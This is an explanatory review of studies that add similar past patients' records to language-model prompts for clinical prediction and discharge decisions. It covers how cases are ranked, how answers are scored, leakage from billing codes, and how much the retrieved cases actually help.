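# Similar past patient cases as context for language models: effects on clinical reasoning, confidence and errors

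## How a language model is given past cases, and how its answers are scored

A large language model can answer questions about a patient from that patient's own record. Researchers have also tried adding the records of similar past patients to the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. They hope the model will use what happened to those patients to assess the current one, as an experienced doctor does. Most research that tests this directly dates from 2025 and 2026.

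Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, had language models predict whether patients with 11 kinds of cancer would be alive 90 days after leaving hospital. The predictions were based on discharge summaries, which run to several pages and describe why a patient came in, how doctors treated them and where they are going next. For a woman with pancreatic cancer, for example, a program searches the summaries of earlier pancreatic cancer patients and pastes the five most similar to hers into the prompt, each followed by that patient's outcome. Her own summary comes last, with the question of whether she will be alive in 90 days, and the model answers in one word.

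The woman is the target patient, and the five earlier patients' records are the retrieved cases. A prompt that contains only her summary and the question is a zero-shot prompt. Adding example patients with their outcomes makes it a few-shot prompt.

### From case pool to answer

The procedure starts with a case pool, the collection of past records that the program may search. Zhan and colleagues took theirs from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database of patients from one Boston medical centre, and had between 264 and 1,733 records for each cancer. *Experience Retrieval-Augmentation with Electronic Health Records Enables Accurate Discharge QA* (Ou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same database but a much larger pool, about 28,000 hospital admissions. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 53,617 published case reports instead of hospital records. Case reports are journal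 articles in which doctors describe single unusual patients.

Studies differ in whether the pool of past cases already contains the answer. Zhan and colleagues kept every test patient out of the pool for that patient's cancer. Lee and colleagues built their questions from case reports, changing details such as the patient's age and adding unrelated illnesses, but left the original reports in the pool. A search can therefore succeed by finding the original report, which makes the question easier to answer than a similar case from a different patient would.

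The program then scores each record in the pool by how closely it matches the target patient, for example on shared diagnosis codes or the wording of the notes, and ranks the records by score. Ou and colleagues first rank patients by their coded diagnoses, drugs and procedures and keep the top 15, then search those 15 discharge summaries for passages relevant to the question.

How many cases to include depends partly on how much text the model can take in. Zhan and colleagues used five cases, which lengthened the average prompt from about 2,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 16,000. They still had to shorten roughly half of the summaries to the first 2,000 tokens and the last 1,000, so a "full" note in their prompts is often missing its middle. Lee and colleagues tried one, three and five case reports, but two of their models had room for only three.

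The program then assembles the prompt. In the cancer experiments, each example stated the task, gave the patient's summary and ended with the correct answer, which was POSITIVE if the patient survived past 90 days and NEGATIVE if the patient died before then. The most similar patient came first and the target patient last. The prompt ended with an instruction to use the target's notes "as well as the knowledge from the previous examples".

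Adding the five cases to the prompt does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. The cases affect the answer only as text in that prompt, and the program does not carry them over to the next one. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, because it continues the training on new data.

A retrieved case can appear in several forms. The model may see the whole note, or only the excerpts that Ou and colleagues select. It may also see a summary, as in one variant where Zhan and colleagues had the model condense every note to at most 250 words under six fixed headings. The outcome may be attached to the case as a label or be part of the text, as when an excerpt lists the drugs a patient went home with. A case can also include a written explanation of how the earlier doctor or program reached the diagnosis. The form affects what the model can infer. For instance,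 from five labelled outcomes it can also infer how common death was among the five patients, whatever their notes contain.

The target patient's own text needs similar care, because a discharge summary often contains the answer to the question. Ou and colleagues cut the text off at the point of decision. For a question about the diagnosis, the model is given the presenting complaint and the first assessments, and for a question about discharge drugs, it is also given the course of the hospital stay. Zhan and colleagues kept the patient's discharge destination in the text, since a doctor would know it at that point. The destination is a strong clue, as 149 of 176 test patients who went to hospice care died within 90 days. The team repeated its main comparisons without these patients and reached the same conclusions.

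### Single cases, general rules and the patient's own chart

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means searching a collection of texts and placing the best matches in the prompt. In medicine the collection usually holds general knowledge. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional version, in which the program fetches passages from the biomedical literature, clinical guidelines or a hospital's protocols. In *AI-Driven Prediction of Cancer Pain Episodes* (2025), for example, the model read a patient's records and medication history alongside the World Health Organization's guidelines on cancer pain, a set of American ones, and the hospital's rules for dosing painkillers.

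A case records what happened to one patient, whereas a guideline states a rule for a class of patients. Ou and colleagues give the example of warfarin, a blood thinner. A reference text supplies the standard dose, but the doctor needs the right dose for someone with a particular mix of illnesses, and the record of a similar patient may show what other doctors chose. In a study by Lee and colleagues, ten American physicians similarly reported turning to case reports and to their peers when a patient fell outside the guidelines. This was common in surgery, internal medicine and oncology but rare in emergency medicine.

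A past case has less authority than a guideline, which an expert panel writes after weighing evidence from many patients. The record of a case shows only what one team did, and that team may have been wrong, or the patient may have recovered in spite of the treatment.

Relevance is also harder to check for past cases than for passages of text. Kim and colleagues had medical experts list the facts that a good answer to each question must contain, then mark which retrieved passages supplied any of them. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. Experts can't mark another patient's record this way, because it contains no facts about the target patient. Experiments with retrieved cases have to use similarity as a substitute for relevance, and much of their purpose is to test whether it is a good one.

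A program can also search the target patient's own chart. EHRNoteQA, a set of questions that Ou and colleagues list for comparison, includes one about the treatment a patient received for an infection of the left breast. The task is to find the answer in that patient's notes, so other patients' records would not help and could interfere.

### Where the idea came from

The use of past cases to solve new problems predates language models. In case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s, programs solved a new problem by finding a similar stored one and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described this as a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution if it fails a test, and retain the result for future use. Their first example is a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two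 weeks earlier.

*Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning* (Koton, 1988) describes CASEY, an early medical program that Koton developed at MIT to explain the symptoms of heart patients. CASEY looked for a similar past patient, listed the differences between the two, and used a causal model of the heart and circulation to decide whether the earlier explanation still held. Koton wrote that programs without such a model copy the old solution over and hope "for the best". In Koton's example, the past patient's electrocardiogram had a strain pattern caused by enlarged heart muscle. The new patient had no such pattern, but CASEY found two other signs of the same enlargement in the new patient's record, so it kept the conclusion and replaced the evidence. If the differences had been too serious, it would have dropped the match and used the causal model alone.

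That criticism applies fairly well to the modern method. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) maps the old cycle onto language models and finds that RAG covers the first two steps, retrieve and reuse. It leaves revise and retain to each application, because there is no general way to detect automatically that a model's solution is wrong. The basic procedure has no step like CASEY's check on the differences between the two patients, so any comparison the model makes happens while it processes the prompt.

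The term RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched 21 million passages of Wikipedia to answer factual questions, and the team fine-tuned both the part that encoded the question and the part that wrote the answer. The later practice of changing only the prompt, without training the model, comes more from work on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, used nearest-neighbour search to fill each prompt with the stored questions most similar to the new one. On 100 general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 46% right when shown the ten nearest examples and 31% when shown the ten farthest.

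Liu and colleagues also found that similar examples worked better than randomly drawn ones. This comparison, the random-example control, shows what similarity adds beyond having examples at all. Their tasks were far from medicine, though. Discharge summaries don't have near-duplicates like those of trivia questions, which may come close to giving away the answer.

### Scoring the answers

A one-word answer hides how close the call was. Zhan and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers, and took death's share of the total as a risk score:

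$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{death})}{P(\text{death}) + P(\text{survival})}$$

If the model gives the death answer a probability of 0.6 and the survival answer 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A decision threshold turns the score into a yes or no. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags a patient as likely to die if the score is 0.5 or more.

Suppose that 100 patients leave hospital and 16 of them die within 90 days. Model A flags 36 patients, including 13 of those who die. Model B flags 18, including 9 of those who die. The scenario is invented, but its death and flagging rates match those in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, where 16% of patients died and the model flagged an average of 36% of patients when given only the note and 18% when the prompt also included five examples.

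| | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| Deaths caught, of 16 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| False alarms | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 56% | 0% |
| Precision | 36% | 50% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 74% | 84% | 84% |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true problems that the model flags, which is 13 of 16 for Model A. Precision is the share of its flags that are true problems, which is 13 of 36. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly. Model A correctly classifies 13 patients who died and 61 who lived, or 74 of 100.

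Model B is ten points more accurate because it raises 14 fewer false alarms, although it misses four more deaths. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag only prompts an early phone call, 14 unnecessary calls may be acceptable to find four more of the patients who die. Model B is also no more accurate than a rule that flags nobody, since 84 of the 100 patients live. In Zhan and colleagues' data from real patients, predicting survival for everyone would also have given a high average accuracy, 83.6%.

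A and B might be the same model with different thresholds. If A's threshold were raised until only 18 patients remained above it, and 9 of those 18 died, the result would be B's column in the table. To compare how well two models tell patients apart, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model scored a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen patient who lived, with a tie counting as half. Sixteen deaths and 84 survivors make 1,344 pairs of one patient who died and one who lived, and an AUROC of 0.86 means that the model orders about 1,156 of them correctly. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

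AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well while giving all of them a risk that is far too high. The Brier score also depends on the scores' actual values. It is the squared difference between each patient's score and outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), averaged over all patients, so lower is better. A survivor with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, and a patient who died with that score adds 0.01. Giving all 100 patients a score of 0.5 yields a Brier score of 0.25, and giving all of them 0.16, the true death rate, yields 0.134 without telling any two patients apart. As Zhan and colleagues point out, a better Brier score can come from better separation of patients or from better calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right), and the score alone does not show which.

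Questions without a yes-or-no answer need other measures. Ou and colleagues ask the model to tick every correct diagnosis in a list, and count an answer as correct only if it ticks all of them and no others. Because this standard is harsh, they also report F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one figure and gives partial credit. For the 100 patients above, F1 would be 0.50 for Model A and 0.53 for Model B. Lee and colleagues ask for free text, and a second language model decides whether the recommended procedure matches the one in the case report. Physicians reviewed 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 93. That is enough agreement to detect large differences between models, but a gap of two or three points is hard to trust.

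## What counts as a similar case

The model reads about the past patients ranked most similar to the target patient. The usual similarity scores count shared words, compare text embeddings, or count shared diagnosis, drug and procedure codes. Some programs also rewrite the target patient's note before searching.

### Shared words and text embeddings

BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a record by the words it shares with the query. Here the query is the target patient's note, or part of it:

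$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

In this formula, $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the record $d$, $|d|$ is the record's length, and $L$ is the average length in the case pool. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is high for words that few records contain, so sharing the word "sarcoidosis" raises the score far more than sharing "pain". The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With $k_1$ at 1.5 and a record of average length, one occurrence of a word adds 1.0 times its IDF, ten occurrences add 2.2 times, and the total never exceeds 2.5 times. The constant $b$ controls how much extra length lowers a record's score.

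BM25 misses synonyms. A note about a "heart attack" gets no credit for matching a record of a "myocardial infarction". Text embeddings largely avoid this problem. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The program then compares two patients by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

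$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Zhan and colleagues ranked their cancer patients by the cosine between embeddings of whole discharge summaries. A cosine of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. They repeated the search with a larger embedding model and with a word-counting method related to BM25, in case the first search was too weak to show a benefit.

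An embedding can miss a detail that reverses the meaning of a text. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may be rated as highly similar. In radiology, *QureRadEmbed* (2026) compared the cosine similarity between pairs of reports with human counts of the clinically significant errors in them. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. An embedding model without radiology training reached 0.207, and extra training on radiological attributes raised that to 0.336. Two measures designed for comparing radiology reports did better, at 0.399 and 0.445.

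### Shared codes

Hospitals also record much of a stay as codes. ICD codes, from the International Classification of Diseases, cover diagnoses and procedures, and NDC codes, from the American National Drug Code, cover drugs. ExpRAG, the program that Ou and colleagues built, treats each patient as three sets of codes and compares two patients set by set with the Jaccard index. This is the number of codes that both patients have, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

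$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A weighted sum then combines the three results into one score:

$$\tau=\lambda_1 J_{\text{diagnoses}}+\lambda_2 J_{\text{drugs}}+\lambda_3 J_{\text{procedures}}$$

Suppose, to invent an example, that the target patient has codes for heart failure, diabetes and atrial fibrillation, and an earlier patient has codes for heart failure, diabetes, high blood pressure and gout. They share two of five distinct diagnoses, which gives 0.4. They also share three of six drugs, which gives 0.5. Each had one procedure, but not the same one, so they share none of two and get 0. With equal weights, which are ExpRAG's default, the total is

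$$\tau=\tfrac{1}{3}(0.4)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0)=0.30$$

The Jaccard index ignores codes that both patients lack. This suits medical records because each patient has only a handful of the many thousands of codes, and never having had malaria doesn't make two patients similar. A doctor can also trace a match back to the codes that produced it, which is much harder with cosine similarity.

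The drawback is that every code within a set counts equally. In Ou and colleagues' dataset, the two most common drug entries are saline for flushing intravenous lines and a stool softener. A match on either shows little more than that both patients were in hospital, but it adds as much to the score as a match on a chemotherapy drug. BM25's IDF term would give such common entries less weight.

The same dataset lists high blood pressure twice, once under its ICD-9 code and once under its ICD-10 code, because American hospitals changed versions in October 2015. Unless a program translates between the two, a patient from before the change and one from after it do not count as having the same condition.

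Programs can combine these methods. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) describes an assistant that matches keywords for diagnoses, other illnesses and treatments, and uses embeddings to compare how patients' illnesses developed. Its case pool holds 36,000 patients, half of them from a simulator.

### Rewriting the query

Doctors' notes often leave the reasoning implicit. A note may list symptoms and test results without stating the question that connects them, so a search on its wording can return patients with the same symptoms from a different cause. In *CRAF*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite the note before the search. The rewritten version has five sections: patient information, clinical presentation, diagnostic assessment, treatment and outcome. In their example, the original note opens with a 60-year-old woman's high blood pressure and neurological deficits, and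 the rewritten version opens with CADASIL, an inherited disease of the brain's small blood vessels.

The model is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it rewrites a note many times and a formula scores each attempt. The program uses the cosine to measure how close each rewritten note is to a set of past cases, both for the whole text and for each section. The model earns a reward if rewriting brings the note closer to cases known to be relevant or moves it away from cases known to be irrelevant. The irrelevant cases come from neighbouring branches of a standard tree of diseases, so the model has to learn fine distinctions. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

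Lin and colleagues tested this on PMC-Patients, a collection of about 167,000 patient summaries from published case reports. They scored each search by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, so a search whose first correct result is in fourth place contributes 0.25. In searches for similar patients, BM25 scored 0.228 and a strong embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding, scored 0.271. Rewriting the notes first raised the embedding model's score to 0.283.

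That gain is small for so much training, and GTE, another embedding model, scored 0.280 with the original notes. When a general model of the same size rewrote the notes without the special training, Qwen3-Embedding's score fell to 0.259. The method helped more with finding relevant articles, raising the MRR from 0.622 to 0.683.

### Who decides that two patients are similar?

To compare rankers against an outside standard of similarity, Ou and colleagues drew 100 target patients, paired each with 100 candidates, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how similar each pair was. The correlation with these ratings was 0.669 for ExpRAG's code score and 0.640 for the best of three text embedding models, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

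The gap is small, and the test favoured the codes. GPT-4o-mini rated diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions separately, and the team averaged the three ratings, so the standard combines the same three ingredients as the code score, with the same equal weights. A ranker that picked up something else of value in the notes, such as how frail a patient was, would not have scored higher for it. In addition, 80 of each target's 100 candidates came from patients who shared at least one code with the target. Ou and colleagues call the ratings "human-like" but report no comparison with clinicians' ratings. Even a perfect match with the ratings would not show that a high-scoring case helps anyone answer a question.

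Clinicians' judgment is a better standard, but clinicians disagree too. *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) notes that non-specialists may accept a broad range of cases as relevant, while specialists may want closer similarity within the same group of diagnoses.

Researchers can also test a ranker against what happened to the patients. Before their main experiment, Zhan and colleagues checked how well a simple statistical model could predict death from each embedding alone. Predictions from the larger embedding model's vectors had an AUROC 0.041 higher, so those vectors carried more information about survival. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of similarity, but it applies only to the outcome being predicted.

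### Finding a known record

A standard that takes less work is to hide one record among many and see whether the search finds it. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) tested 12 embedding set-ups this way on three collections of 500 documents each: dictated medical notes, PMC-Patients case reports, and notes written by a language model. It also compared two forms of query (keywords and full sentences) and four ways of dividing up the documents, for 288 combinations in total.

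The choice of embedding model accounted for 40.8% of the variation in average scores, the type of document for 24.6%, the form of the query for 19.2%, and how the documents were divided for only 0.2%. The ranking of models also changed from one collection to another. With keyword queries, the best model on dictated notes had an MRR of 0.768, but only 0.460 on case reports, where plain BM25 reached 0.881. A ranker that scores well elsewhere may not do so on a hospital's own notes, so the hospital has to test it there.

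Training on medical text did not guarantee a good ranker either. ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, came near the bottom on all three collections. It gave random pairs of dictated notes an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, so almost every patient looked similar to every other.

Some models also did worse on long documents. On case reports, one OpenAI embedding model scored 0.515 for the shortest third of documents and 0.282 for the longest. The typical document in the study had about 400 tokens, far fewer than most discharge summaries, so the problem could be worse in real hospital searches.

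BM25's score on case reports rose to 0.999 when the query was a full sentence or two taken from the report it had to find. Every word of the query, often including rare medical terms, was therefore in the correct document, so the score doesn't show that shared words are all a search needs. Mikkelsen repeated the test with queries that GPT-4o wrote from a list of facts about each report, and BM25 still scored 0.980. However, each of these queries also described one particular report, and the task was still to find it.

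A doctor with a new patient has a different task. The pool holds no record of this illness in this patient, so the search has to find another patient whose case is informative. Lin and colleagues come closer to this by counting two case reports as a match if they appear in the same article or if one article cites the other. BM25's MRR on that task was 0.228. Some of the drop from 0.999 must come from the size of the pool, since Mikkelsen sampled only 500 of the reports, but the task is also much harder when the right answer is a different patient described in different words.

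Citations are also an imperfect standard. A doctor may cite an earlier report because the disease was the same, because a drug had the same side effect, or only to show how rare the condition is.

### Alike on paper, in disease and in treatment

These tests mix up several meanings of "similar". Two records can contain much the same words or codes. Two patients can have the same disease at a similar stage, even if their doctors describe it differently. Two patients can also need similar care, which is often what a doctor wants to know.

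Two invented men of 70 have pneumonia, diabetes and high blood pressure, and their notes are nearly identical. The earlier patient had no allergies and recovered on amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The target patient once had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin. If the earlier note includes the words "no penicillin allergy", BM25 counts them as a match with the target's note. An embedding represents several pages of notes, and the allergy is only one line of them. If the men share eight diagnosis codes and the target has a ninth for the allergy, their Jaccard index for diagnoses is still 8/9, or 0.89. Each method would probably rank the earlier patient near the top, and he is a good match both on paper and in disease, but the drug that cured him could kill the target patient.

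A more useful case might be a younger woman with pneumonia, no diabetes and the same allergy, because her record shows what doctors gave instead. All three methods would rank her case lower.

Suppose the decisive difference between the two men is kidney failure. It changes the treatment, because failing kidneys clear many drugs too slowly and the usual dose can build up. It also changes the prognosis, so they are no longer alike in disease. The only early sign of it in the hospital stay might be a blood test result, and ExpRAG's score leaves out laboratory results, as Ou and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking formulas only add up a total, whereas Koton's 1980s program CASEY listed the differences between two patients and checked whether each one mattered.

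Which differences between patients matter depends on the question. For predicting death within 90 days, a penicillin allergy is nearly irrelevant and kidney failure is very important. For choosing an antibiotic, both matter. *MedHEB* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about searching medical images and reports, where closeness "lacks a single clinical definition". Its 107 search tasks use different definitions of a correct match. Models that did well at matching images to text were less reliable at matching different types of scan of the same patient.

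In *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026) tried to measure different kinds of similarity separately. They worked with cancer doctors in Brno, Czech Republic, to define ten categories, including medical history, medication, side effects and type of treatment. For each category, their program compared patients using only the relevant paragraphs of their notes. Three clinicians rated the similarity of 50 pairs of breast cancer patients from 0 to 10 in every category.

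The best versions of the program had an average Kendall's tau of 0.31 with the clinicians' ratings. Ignoring ties, the program and the clinicians put about two out of three pairs of candidates in the same order, compared with one in two by guessing. For one of these versions, agreement ranged from 0.05 in the weakest category to 0.62 in the strongest. Keeping only the relevant paragraphs barely helped on average, since the best version without that step scored 0.30.

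The clinicians also agreed poorly on allergies, side effects and social history, and Zelina and colleagues consider the results for those categories unreliable. The lack of a dependable standard for allergies is a problem because an allergy can rule out a treatment completely.

### Codes that do not exist yet

Code-based ranking also has a timing problem. According to MIMIC's *diagnoses_icd* documentation, trained staff assign diagnosis codes by reading the signed notes, and the hospital bills for them at discharge. Each code is tied to a whole hospital stay. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* adds that such codes usually carry no record of when the doctors made the diagnosis, and that billing can lead staff to code too much or too little. The delay is harmless for past patients, whose stays are over, but a program that uses the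 target patient's codes from the current stay is using information that would not yet be available during that stay.

The effect can be very large. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only the diagnosis codes from a hospital stay to predict death during that stay, in MIMIC-IV data. The models had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which staff could hardly have assigned early enough for the prediction to be useful. Of 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within a stay, 37 used codes from that stay.

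ExpRAG appears to choose similar cases partly by using codes that staff assigned after the final diagnosis, even when the question asks for that diagnosis. The workflow diagram in Ou and colleagues' paper shows the program looking up the target patient's diagnoses, drugs and procedures by the admission number of the hospital stay that the question is about.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could matter. A man came in with neck pain and tingling in both arms, and the correct answers were a disc osteophyte (a bony growth beside a spinal disc) and spinal stenosis (a narrowing of the spinal canal). ExpRAG retrieved patients with herniated discs and stenosis, and Ou and colleagues say those cases helped confirm the diagnosis. But if the man's own codes already included stenosis, the program found stenosis patients because his doctors had already made the diagnosis. The model could also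 read his scan results, which supported the same diagnosis.

To address leakage, Ou and colleagues take the correct answers from the doctors' discharge summaries instead of the code tables, hide the later parts of the target patient's note, and merge answer options that overlap. These steps control what the model reads about the target patient and which options it sees, but they do not affect how the program chooses the retrieved cases.

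This makes the comparison with text embeddings uneven, because the text rankers searched with only the question, the answer options and the permitted background. Some of ExpRAG's advantage in answer accuracy may therefore come from hindsight. Ou and colleagues don't report a run that used only codes from earlier stays, so the size of the effect is unknown.

One result suggests that leaked diagnosis codes are not the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 got 10.9% of diagnosis questions fully right when cases were ranked by diagnosis codes alone, compared with 18.8% when all three code types had equal weight. If the improvement came only from diagnosis codes that revealed the answer, ranking by them alone should have worked best. This is not conclusive, because drugs and procedures from later in the stay can also reveal a diagnosis. A coronary stent, for example, is strong evidence of heart disease.

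The problem is less serious for questions about discharge drugs and instructions. By discharge, the doctors know the diagnoses and what treatment the patient has had, even if nobody has entered the final billing codes. A hospital could get much the same information from the chart.

For diagnosis questions, a fairer version would use only codes from earlier stays. Ramadan and colleagues consider it safe to assume that doctors already know about chronic conditions from previous visits, such as diabetes. But those codes would not cover the new illness that brought the patient in, and a first-time patient would have no earlier codes.

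## Studies that report better answers with similar cases

The main argument for showing a model past cases is that patients often have several conditions at once, and a general rule may not cover the combination. In an example from Ou and colleagues, someone asks about their father, who has severe kidney disease and had a heart valve replaced two weeks ago. He takes 5 mg of warfarin a day, but his INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, is still low. The search finds two patients with the same kidney disease and operation. Doctors cut one patient's dose from 5 mg to 3 mg after ten days, and gradually raised the other's to 4 mg.

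The example is less reassuring than it looks. One dose was cut and the other raised, and the model's advice is to monitor the father closely and change his dose gradually. That is sensible, but it leaves open whether to raise or lower the dose. The first case also lists a low INR as a reason for the cut, although a low INR normally calls for more warfarin. A model that copied that decision could make the father's problem worse.

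Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about patients who fall outside the guidelines. They cite studies in which only 55% to 57% of recommended treatments were carried out in routine practice. This is weak evidence, because doctors can fail to follow a guideline that fits the patient.

### Decisions at discharge

Ou and colleagues tested ExpRAG on 1,280 multiple-choice questions about patients in MIMIC-IV. The questions covered which diagnoses belong in the discharge summary (436), which drugs the patient should go home with (444), and which discharge instruction is best (400). Nine models answered from the target patient's background alone, then with excerpts from the records of similar patients. The researchers selected those patients either with a text embedding or with ExpRAG, which picked 15 by their shared codes.

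With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, ExpRAG raised accuracy on instructions from 85.3% to 91.5%, or 25 more of the 400 questions. F1 for drugs rose from 0.622 to 0.678, while F1 for diagnoses barely moved, from 0.459 to 0.462. Averaging the published results over all nine models gives:

| | No cases | Cases ranked by text | Cases ranked by codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, accuracy | 83.8% | 86.6% | 87.7% |
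| Diagnoses, F1 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.501 |
| Drugs, F1 | 0.438 | 0.497 | 0.533 |

For instructions and drugs, the text-ranked cases alone produced roughly two thirds of the improvement. For diagnoses, only the code-ranked cases helped, but the codes may have given ExpRAG information that was only known later. Complete answers remained rare. Even the best model got only 11.7% of the drug questions fully right.

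The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 5.2%, compares ExpRAG with the text-based ranker. It measures how much better one way of choosing similar patients was than another, not how much the cases helped compared with having none. It is also unclear which models the average covers, because Ou and colleagues reported the same 5.2% in a 2025 version of the paper with five models, then dropped one of those models and added five others.

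Neither comparison shows whether the patients had to be similar for the answers to improve, because Ou and colleagues did not try answering the questions with randomly chosen patients. In the appendix, random patients appear only among the candidates rated for similarity.

This gap is serious because of how the team built the questions. The wrong options in the drug questions are other drugs that the same patient received in hospital. For a 59-year-old woman recovering from surgery, the correct answers are an antibiotic, a painkiller and a hormone treatment, and the wrong ones include a saline flush and an intravenous fluid. Almost any discharge summary would show a model that patients don't go home with those. The wrong diagnoses are conditions that staff coded during the stay but the doctor left out of the discharge diagnosis. Past summaries from the same hospital may teach the model what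 doctors there tend to list, whether or not the patients are similar.

The choice of passages also mattered a great deal. GPT-3.5 got 73.0% of the instruction questions right without cases. When Ou and colleagues kept ExpRAG's choice of patients fixed and tried six ways of picking passages from their summaries, accuracy ranged from 68.0% to 79.5%, and three methods did worse than using no cases. Varying the number of patients from 5 to 25 had a smaller effect, with accuracy between 78.8% and 82.3%.

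All nine models in the main comparison improved on instructions. A tenth model, the medical Baichuan-M1, fell from 89.8% to 86.3%. It sometimes confused the target patient with the retrieved ones, and more than 5% of its responses contained no usable answer.

### Predicting cancer outcomes

Anil and colleagues reported a gain in AUROC, which a model can't raise just by ticking more or fewer options. They studied breast cancer and glioma (a type of brain tumour) at a single institution, using the method that Zhan and colleagues later replicated on MIMIC-IV.

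Anil and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama-3, an open model from Meta. For glioma, the 70-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.742 with the full notes alone to 0.813 with five summarised cases. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains in AUROC were not statistically significant.

The larger model got better at telling glioma patients apart, but the similar cases may not be the whole reason. The comparison also replaced full notes with summaries, and shorter notes alone might have helped. The wording of the instruction also usually differs between prompts with and without examples, as Zhan and colleagues point out. Anil and colleagues did not include a random-example control either, so the contribution of similarity is unknown.

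Similar patients might have been unusually useful in that study partly because the outcomes lay months to years after diagnosis, and a patient's own notes may reveal less about events that far ahead. Given full notes and no examples, the model also put nearly all the glioma patients in the same class. Zhan and colleagues suggest that examples may help most in this situation, especially when they are short and uniform in structure.

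### When the answer is in the pool

The largest gains were on OGCaReBench, which Lee and colleagues built from published case reports. Each of its 639 questions describes a patient for whom the standard options have run out and asks for the next step. Eight physicians rated the questions and answers from 1 to 5, and the team kept only those rated 4 or 5. GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% correctly by itself and 82.2% with five retrieved reports. Adding just one report retrieved by the best search program raised the scores of all nine models by 20 to 26 percentage points.

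However, the report behind each question was still in the case pool, and when Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 that report directly, it got 89.8% right. They also measured how often the search found it. These figures allow a rough check on whether the reports about other patients helped. If they had no effect, GPT-5.2 should score 89.8% when the source report is in the prompt and 56.0% when it isn't. With $r$ as the share of questions for which the search finds the source report, the expected accuracy is

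$$r \times 89.8\% + (1-r) \times 56.0\%$$

| Reports in the prompt | Source report among them | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 82.4% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 84.0% | 82.2% |

The actual scores are slightly below the expected ones in every row, so there is no sign that other patients' reports helped. The check is only approximate, because a question whose source is hard to find may also be harder to answer. The benchmark does show that a model can make good use of a report that contains the answer, even when the question alters some of the patient's details. It provides much less evidence about new patients whose cases nobody has written up.

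Adding more reports could also lower scores. OpenBioLLM, a medical model that can take in only about 8,000 tokens, rose from 37.6% to 63.1% with one report but fell to 47.6% with three. MedGemma can take in 128,000 tokens, but it also scored lower with five reports (59.8%) than with three (64.0%).

In *MultiDx*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a milder version of the same issue, in which the pool may contain a different patient with the same diagnosis. Their pool held 13,092 cases from published reports, each with the reasoning that led to the diagnosis, and they tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 300 other cases. For each test case, their program used BM25 to retrieve the ten most similar cases and gave them to the model. The model's first diagnosis was correct for 39.3% of patients, up from 36.0%, a difference of ten patients.

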